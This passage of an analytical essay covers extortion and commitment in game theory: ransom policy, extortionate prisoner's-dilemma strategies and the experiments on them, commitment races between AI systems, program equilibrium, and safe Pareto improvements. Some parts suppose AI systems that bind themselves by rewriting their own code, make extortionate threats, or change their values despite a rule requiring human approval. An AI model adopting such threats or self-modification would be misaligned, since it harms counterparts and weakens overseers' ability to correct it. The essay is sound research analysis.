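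Suppose policy caused all of these differences, and that paying would bring 87% more kidnappings, the highest of Brandt and colleagues' estimates. For every 100 hostages taken under a policy of refusal, kidnappers would take 187 under a policy of paying. They would kill 47 of the 100 and about 22 of the 187. Paying would have to bring almost four times as many kidnappings before refusing saved hostages' lives.

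This calculation overstates the case for paying. Jihadist groups were fighting the United States and often wanted revenge, so they would probably have killed more Americans than other hostages under any ransom policy. The calculation also leaves out the people terrorists kill using ransom money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy. Still, the figures show why evidence of deterrence isn't enough to recommend refusing to pay. A government also has to know how much worse refusal makes things for citizens who are kidnapped anyway.

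### A strategy that extorts without threats

In the usual version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can enforce an unfair division of the gains without the other's agreement. A player's surplus is her average score per round minus 1. An extortioner with a factor of 3 guarantees that her long-run surplus is three times her opponent's, whatever he does.

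She needs to remember only the last round. The table gives a strategy of this kind that researchers later used in experiments.

| Last round | Extortioner's and opponent's points | Chance that she cooperates next | Change in her rate of cooperation | Her surplus minus 3 × his |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 and 3 | 9/13 | −4/13 | −4 |
| Only she cooperated | 0 and 5 | 0 | −13/13 | −13 |
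| Only he cooperated | 5 and 0 | 7/13 | +7/13 | +7 |
| Both defected | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column shows the difference between her chance of cooperating next and her last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In every row it is exactly one-thirteenth of the last column. Her rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so these differences must average zero over a long game. The last column must therefore average zero too, which means her average surplus is three times his.

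If the opponent always defects, she soon does the same, and both average 1 point. If he tosses a coin each round, he averages 1.52 and she averages 2.56. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so he averages 1.91 and she averages 3.73. A player who adjusts his behaviour to raise his own score will therefore learn to cooperate every time. He then averages much less than the 3 points he would get from mutual cooperation, while she averages more.

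Press and Dyson call such a player "evolutionary", and think that only someone who considers how his opponent reasons can do better. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. By defecting, the target gives up a surplus of 0.91 points a round and deprives the extortioner of 2.73. If this persuades her to cooperate fairly, he gains 1.09 points in every later round. Refusing therefore raises his total score if she gives way before about 55% of the game is over, and lowers it if she never does.

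The ratio holds even if she knows nothing about him, but how much she earns depends on whether he gives in. If he refused, she would average only 1, so if she could foresee his refusal, she would do better to offer him fair terms from the start. She has no reason to offer fair terms to an opponent known to pursue his own short-term gain.

### Whether people give in

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) paired 60 biology students with computer programs for 60 rounds. Half of the students faced an extortionate program and half a generous one, which encouraged cooperation but never earned more than its partner. The students didn't know that they were playing against computers. Always cooperating would have earned them the most against either kind of program, but they cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against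 extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated.

The extortionate programs beat their human partners, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10% less lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions, so many may have refused to cooperate out of something like the pride that Schwarz recommends to followers of CDT. The experiment shows that people are willing to refuse, but it didn't test whether refusing deters extortionists, because the programs couldn't learn or choose their partners.

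People behave differently when they know that their opponent is a machine and have time to learn. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, assigned 256 students to eight conditions. The students played 60 or 500 rounds against either the extortionate strategy in the table or a generous one, and only some knew that their opponent was a computer. Against students who knew and played 500 rounds, the extortionate strategy averaged 2.94 points and the generous one 2.26. These students cooperated with the extortionate strategy in 68% of rounds, and in 76% of the last hundred. The generous strategy did better against students who didn't know, even over 500 rounds. When students knew but played only 60 rounds, there was no clear difference between the two strategies' scores.

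People may refuse a human partner because they hope to change his behaviour, and give in to a program once they realise it won't change. Refusal would then be a reasonable way to seek better terms. But people may also care less about unfair treatment from a machine, which is closer to how Wang and colleagues explain the result. An experiment to separate these explanations would have to tell students that a human partner had committed to a fixed strategy.

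Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, let students play each other for 49 rounds, so extortioners could respond if their partners refused to give in. In some pairs, one player would receive a €10 bonus for earning at least 10% more than the other. Ten of the 18 players with this incentive succeeded. Their partners often defected in protest, but the players who seemed to be extorting didn't become more cooperative. The protests made extortion less profitable than generosity, and only the bonus made up for the loss. In pairs with no bonus, some players were generous and none appeared to extort.

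The bonus had the same effect as publicity for a terrorist group, because it rewarded extortion even when the target resisted. The evidence is fairly weak, since Becks and Milinski found only 19 extortioners and identified them afterwards from their results. But it suggests that refusing works less well against someone who has another reason to extort.

Extortion can also be profitable when one player has more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), the 13 stronger players who extorted their partners averaged 27.1 cents, while the 16 who didn't averaged 22.1. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the other partners, but cooperated at least as often. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people also try to extort one another in other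 social dilemmas. They succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. In the other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down.

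## Who gains by committing first

Press and Dyson's extortioner profits because her strategy is fixed and her opponent adapts to it. The game of Chicken shows the same advantage in a single encounter. Two drivers speed towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 100.

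A driver who can't tell what the other driver will do should go straight only if she is more than 95% sure that he'll swerve. But suppose she sees him pull off his steering wheel and throw it out of the window. She will now lose 1 by swerving or 100 by going straight, so she swerves and he gets his 5. The rules are the same, but she faces a different problem because he can no longer swerve.

In a game of chicken, a driver has a reason to remove his steering wheel only if he expects the other driver to notice and respond. Under the responsive distribution D_T, someone who always makes the best reply to what she sees, as a follower of CDT does, will therefore meet many drivers who have removed theirs, so her willingness to respond puts her at a disadvantage.

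It doesn't follow that she should throw out her own wheel. Suppose that two drivers who are both willing to respond toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each of them 2 on average. If h is the share of drivers who have committed to going straight, the average payoffs are:

committed: 5(1 − h) − 100h

responsive: 2(1 − h) − h

Committing is better only if h is below 1/34, or about 2.9%. If each driver lost only 10 in a crash, the limit would be 25%. Committed drivers do better when they are rare, unlike Gauthier's constrained maximisers, who do better when there are more of them.

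An extortionist can commit too. Suppose he demands 1, threatens damage worth 10, and binds himself to threaten everybody and punish every refusal, whatever his targets' policies are. A target who learns this before settling on a policy will pay. If she is already known as a refuser, he'd do better not to bind himself. A commenter on Mikhail Samin's essay *How to Give in to Threats without Incentivizing Them* points out that their positions are symmetric. Each wants a policy that doesn't depend on the other's, the target so that he'll leave her alone and the extortionist so that she'll pay. If both adopt such policies, he carries out a threat that earns him nothing and she loses 10. The commenter thinks that cooperation among targets, for example, could break the symmetry in their favour, but that other things could break it in the extortionists' favour.

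### Races to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when everyone understands this advantage. Kokotajlo considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone behaved badly to create their present options. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation matters more. Two such agents each want to commit first.

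One agent commits before another, in the sense that matters here, if the other has learned about her commitment by the time he makes his own. This need not match the order in which they act. Suppose Ann fixes her demand on Monday and posts it to Ben, who fixes his on Tuesday without opening the letter. Ann gains nothing by being earlier, because Ben's demand doesn't depend on hers. If Ben had instead predicted Ann's demand a year in advance and adjusted his own to fit, Ann would have been first even though she hadn't yet acted.

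This gives agents a reason to commit while they still know very little. An agent that thinks carefully about the other side may learn what it is committed to, and will then give way if it responds to commitments. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Both would gain if they kept passing for longer, but each wants to take the money just before the other does. Similarly, all agents would be better off if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner.

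In ordinary life the stakes are usually low enough for reputation to prevent this. Even one of Kokotajlo's cowards will keep his lunch money from a bully if handing it over would lead to more bullying. People are also bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't commit to it. Kokotajlo worries about advanced AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves by changing their own code and prove to others that they had done so. He isn't certain this is a big problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more thought.

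### When fair demands collide

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory, and each then binds itself to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. Neither is trying to exploit anyone, but they define a fair share differently, and when they meet many years later, they end up at war.

A small bargaining problem shows how this can happen. One agent receives x and the other receives y, where x + y is at most 2 and y is at most 1. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

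Two standard definitions of a fair agreement lead to different outcomes here. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, x × y, which gives each agent 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The first agent could have gained at most 2 and the second at most 1, so they get two-thirds of those amounts, 4/3 and 2/3.

Suppose the first agent insists on 4/3 because it accepts the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and the second insists on 1 because it accepts the Nash solution. Their demands add up to 7/3, more than the 2 available, so both get nothing. Either could have prevented this by asking for 1/3 less. If each had accepted the other's solution, the first would have asked for 1 and the second for 2/3, leaving 1/3 unclaimed.

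Careful reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent the collision. The first agent can safely ask for 1, which is compatible with either of the second agent's possible demands, but asking for 4/3 is a better bet if it is more than 75% confident that the second agent accepts Kalai-Smorodinsky. The second agent can safely ask for 2/3, but asking for 1 is a better bet if it is more than two-thirds confident that the first accepts Nash. If each is 80% confident, they expect to get about 1.07 and 0.8 from the larger demands, which is more than the safe demands would give them. If both make the larger demands, they get nothing because the demands are incompatible.

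DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes such bargaining problems from collective action problems. Players in a prisoner's dilemma may agree that they'd like to both cooperate and only need a way to get there, while players in a bargaining problem disagree about which outcome to reach. He argues that becoming more capable helps agents with collective action problems, but that there is no obvious guarantee that it solves bargaining problems, because the obstacle is another agent who is also becoming more capable.

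### Ignoring commitments

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. On this view, if someone commits to demanding an unfair share because he expects you to give way, you should respond as you would if he had made the same demand without committing to it, so he gains nothing by committing early. Samin defends the same position and argues that the time at which you learn of a commitment needn't affect your decision.

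An updateless agent seems suited to this problem, because she follows the policy that looked best before she saw the missing steering wheel. But Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so the outcome depends on what the agent believed at the time. In Chicken, suppose she originally thought that 1% of drivers had committed to going straight. Always going straight then has an expected payoff of 3.95, compared with 1.97 for responding to the other driver, so she goes straight. If she had thought it was 5%, responding would have been better, with an expected payoff of 1.85 compared with −0.25 for going straight. Two updateless drivers who both started at 1% will crash, even though each can see that the other has no steering wheel, because each still considers going straight the best policy by her original beliefs.

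Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless decision-making, argues that this difficulty is general. If your action depends on what others do, you can adapt to them, but they can also steer you. An updateless agent can learn anything she likes, but she has to decide in advance which information will affect her actions, and no rule for deciding this works well for all starting beliefs. Soto doubts that superintelligent agents would all start from beliefs that let them coordinate.

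DiGiovanni adds that when two updateless agents refuse to respond to each other's demands, they're playing an ordinary game of Chicken where neither can see the other. He accepts that updatelessness can prevent one kind of collision. An agent who insisted on the Nash solution only because she had never heard of the alternative could ask what she would have committed to if she had known about it. But this doesn't help an agent who knew about both and bet on the wrong one.

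He mainly objects to the idea that a fair agent can rely on others to respond well to her policy. She has decided not to adapt to them, so it's odd for her to be confident that they'll adapt to her. She also can't assume that all capable agents will arrive at the same policy, because two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently or start from different evidence. Nor can we assume that they'll converge on the most effective way to bargain, because what works best depends on whom they expect to bargain with. Trying to rank theories by a fixed set of problems raised the same difficulty.

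Wei Dai is also less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists. Dai has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. A commenter on Samin's essay recalls Yudkowsky calling this an open problem.

Yudkowsky's answer seems right about people who commit because they expect it to work on you. If committing reliably fails, they have no reason to do it. But his answer can't deter somebody who committed before learning anything about you, or who guessed wrong about how you would respond. How much this matters depends on how many such people there are, and the two sides mostly disagree about that.

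### Is there any hurry?

An April 2025 essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that a superintelligence could take its time. On this account, it doesn't need to commit before the other side does, only before looking at what the other side has committed to. It can avoid looking by not simulating the other side until it has finished thinking. The only other deadline is remote, and comes when it has thought for so long that simulating it would take more computation than others can spare.

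Two agents who commit without looking can still make incompatible demands, so the essay also suggests a way to limit the damage. Suppose each demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then destroys a further half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. The second penalty is needed because without it someone could demand 70% at no risk, getting 70% if the other side turned out to be modest and 49% otherwise.

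This works well when the demands add up to only slightly more than 100%. If both agents demand d percent, with d above 50, and apply the same rules, each ends up with 200 − 3d percent. Demands of 60% leave each with only 20%, and demands of two-thirds or more leave nothing. The essay assumes that superintelligent agents will guess each other's demands fairly accurately, but whether they can is much of what the two sides disagree about.

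The essay's author soon became less confident, and in a note of 13 April put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because agents might accidentally imagine each other too accurately while deciding what to demand. A second note, on 16 April, described a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an agent refuses to give in to anyone who has bound himself to an ultimatum, but makes an exception for people who did so before they could have known about the exception. She seems to lose nothing by this, because she avoids a fight with those people and, by definition, her exception didn't encourage them. But if many agents reason this way, binding yourself early and in ignorance becomes a winning strategy again. The author still thinks the penalties could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

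A commenter on the essay suggests that agents could refuse anyway, to punish the original decision to be unfair. If most people who present ultimatums deliberately made themselves inflexible and hid it, it makes sense to be suspicious of all of them. This suspicion would discourage anyone who could foresee it, but not the people in the exception, who committed without foreseeing anything.

### When players can read each other's code

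Collisions happen partly because neither side can see the other's commitment in time. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a setting in which both can. Each player submits a computer program to play for her, and each program can read the other's text before acting. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in a paper also called *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

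In the prisoner's dilemma from the extortion experiments, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 5. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Each then gets 3. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's program defects, so neither gains by switching.

This cooperation doesn't require FDT. DiGiovanni notes that followers of CDT would be happy to submit such programs, because the program they submit causally affects any program that reads it. CDT recommends defecting only when an agent must choose between plain cooperation and plain defection.

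However, the same device supports much less fair outcomes. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any outcome the players can reach, as long as each gets at least what she could secure if the others tried to minimize her payoff, which is 1 in this prisoner's dilemma. So both players could submit a program under which, if the texts match, the first player defects 60% of the time and the second always cooperates. The first then averages 4.2 and the second 1.2. The second has no reason to submit a different program, since she would then get at most 1. In the bargaining problem, programs can sustain the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, or an agreement that gives the first agent everything.

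The theory and the rules of the game therefore don't determine how well the theory's followers do in a world of readable programs. A follower of CDT might average 3, 4.2 or 1.2, depending on which programs people expect one another to submit. The responsive distribution D_T isn't defined until we specify those expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, describe a similar difficulty in choosing which game a group of agents will play. When games have many possible equilibria, it is unclear how to judge which of two games is better.

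Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are also fragile, because an extra space in one makes both defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing texts. These programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, so small differences in wording don't matter. But the players still need to settle on an outcome. If the first player is known to have submitted the program that gives her 4.2, the second can accept 1.2 or get at most 1, so the players now race to submit a program first.

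### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

One remedy is to give in to unfair demands often enough to avoid most fights, but not often enough to make the demands profitable. Yudkowsky introduced it in a work of fiction, and Samin applies it to commitment races generally. Suppose that in an ultimatum game over $10 you consider $5 fair, and someone offers you $4, keeping $6. You accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. He then averages slightly less than $5, so he would have done better to make a fair offer. You average about $3.33, whereas you would get nothing if you always refused. If he offers only $1, you accept with a probability just below 5/9. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, which presents the rule for a split of ten, stresses that the aim is not to retaliate harder against worse offers, since an unfair offer could be an honest mistake.

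In Chicken, Samin treats the average payoff of 2 from a coin toss as fair. If the other driver has thrown out his steering wheel, you swerve with 97% probability. He then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 he would have averaged from the coin toss.

The rule also makes disagreements about fairness less damaging. In the bargaining problem, suppose the first agent proposes its Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 4/3, and the second thinks each should get 1. The second accepts the 2/3 it is offered with a probability slightly below 3/4. The first agent then averages just under 1 and the second about 1/2, whereas both would have got nothing if each had insisted on its own demand.

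The rule works on someone who hasn't adopted it, as long as he knows about it and can still change his offer. If he is already committed to offering $4, following the rule gets you an average of $3.33 instead of $4. Compared with a fair $5, each $4 offer costs you $1 if you always accept and about $1.67 if you follow the rule, so you come out ahead only if the rule prevents at least 40% of such offers. In Chicken, it has to prevent about half of your encounters with committed drivers, because you now lose an average of 3.97 in each one instead of 1.

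People who can make a second offer can also exploit the rule. One commenter describes somebody who begins by demanding $9 and, if you refuse, offers an even split. Under the rule he averages about $7.20. You could refuse every first offer from such a person, but it's hard to tell him apart from someone who makes a better offer because he has learned something new.

You also need to know what the other side stands to gain. If you don't, Samin advises not giving in at all. Another commenter asks about a boulder rolling towards your car, which you should obviously avoid even though you know nothing about its payoffs. Samin replies that you should swerve for natural boulders but not for ones somebody created to make you swerve. This distinction is right in principle, but it gives people a reason to make their threats look like natural hazards.

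### Commitments that can be withdrawn

The two drivers would be safer if every commitment had a waiting period before it became binding, and if whoever committed second could make her decision depend on whether the first commitment stood. Committing first would still be an advantage, but if both drivers committed without knowing about each other, they would have time to discover the conflict, and the second could withdraw to avoid a crash.

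This requires everyone to make their commitments in the same place. A driver who throws out his steering wheel with no waiting period has an advantage over drivers who can still get theirs back.

Conditional commitments have the same weakness. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may end up bound to 60%. They might try to prevent this by demanding 60% unless the other has already made an incompatible commitment. But if one system would then accept whatever is left, the other could find this out and bind itself to demand 90%, leaving the first with 10%. Knowing this, the first may prefer to keep its unconditional demand.

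Tennenholtz's copying program is also a conditional commitment, but it avoids this kind of exploitation because it defects against anyone who hasn't adopted it. Doing so sacrifices fairly little in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting against a defector yields 1 instead of 0. In Chicken, the equivalent would be to crash into anyone who hadn't adopted the program.

Yudkowsky has also suggested a compromise procedure for agents with different ideas of fairness. If you reject my offer, I make another that is worse for me and slightly worse for you, and you do the same. We eventually reach an agreement that wastes something but is still better than a fight. Neither of us gains by starting with a larger demand. DiGiovanni accepts this as long as both sides take part, but he describes an AI called Clippy that has reason not to. Clippy is confident that its opponent, Friendly, will back down if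 the alternative is a costly fight. Clippy stays out of the procedure because, if it joined, Friendly would no longer fear that fight and might demand more.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to keep everyone's demands the same but make conflict less destructive. CLR's agenda describes a safe Pareto improvement as a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Agents can adopt such a change without agreeing on what is fair.

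The oldest example is a surrogate goal. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first wrote about it publicly a year later. In Baumann's example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can press a button that destroys $10,000 of his money and $500 of her own. Bob could make himself care as much about a worthless sculpture as about the $10,000, so that he would be just as likely to pay to save it. If smashing the sculpture would cost Alice $490, she would rather threaten that. She gets paid as often as before, but when Bob refuses, he loses only the sculpture, which he didn't value before he adopted the goal.

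As with Schwarz's proud agent, this is an improvement by the standards Bob had before he changed his desires. Smashing the sculpture also shouldn't be too cheap for Alice. If it cost her only $10, threatening Bob would be profitable whenever he was more than 1% likely to pay, compared with about 33% for the button, so he might receive many more threats.

This remedy has an advantage over the others because Alice doesn't have to adopt a surrogate goal herself or agree to anything. She only has to believe that Bob's new desire is genuine and be free to choose which threat to make. If she has already bound herself to use the button, the sculpture doesn't help. This remedy therefore has a deadline too. According to the agenda, surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making other commitments about bargaining.

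A second example is renegotiation. Each agent submits a program that bargains exactly as the agent would have anyway. If the result is a conflict and both agents have submitted such programs, the programs propose outcomes that would be better for everyone and adopt one if their proposals match. Against an agent without such a program, the program follows the original strategy, so the agent that submitted it loses nothing by having offered to renegotiate, but any conflict is as bad as it would have been.

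DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give conditions under which agents would each choose to take part. Under these conditions, each agent does at least as well as if it had given in completely to the other's demand. In the bargaining problem, giving in would have got the first agent 1 and the second 2/3. So if their demands are incompatible, they are guaranteed at least those amounts instead of nothing, even though neither has changed its mind about fairness.

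Because the first agent is guaranteed at least 1 from a collision however much it demands, it is tempted to demand all 2. The second agent's guarantee then falls to zero, because it would get nothing by giving in. If the second agent foresees this, it has the same reason as Clippy to stay out. The agenda therefore looks for conditions that would reassure the second agent. One candidate is that an agent's demands must not depend on whether the other takes part. A stricter one is that they must not depend on whether it *expects* the other to take part. Either would solve the problem if others could check that an agent met it, but checking means finding out what the agent would have demanded in circumstances that never arose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify only afterwards.

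CLR expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers could accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but it would also prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal if no human were left to approve it. CLR's agenda includes testing whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out these improvements, and explaining the risk to AI companies.

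A critic replied in the comments that smart agents would solve the whole problem without such help, and cited Samin's rule for accepting unfair offers. The agenda's defender answered that the rule discourages people from threatening an agent they know follows it, but that someone may have committed to a threat when he expected the agent to follow a different policy. Renegotiation can make the resulting fight less destructive, but only if the threatener left himself free to accept something better than carrying out the threat.
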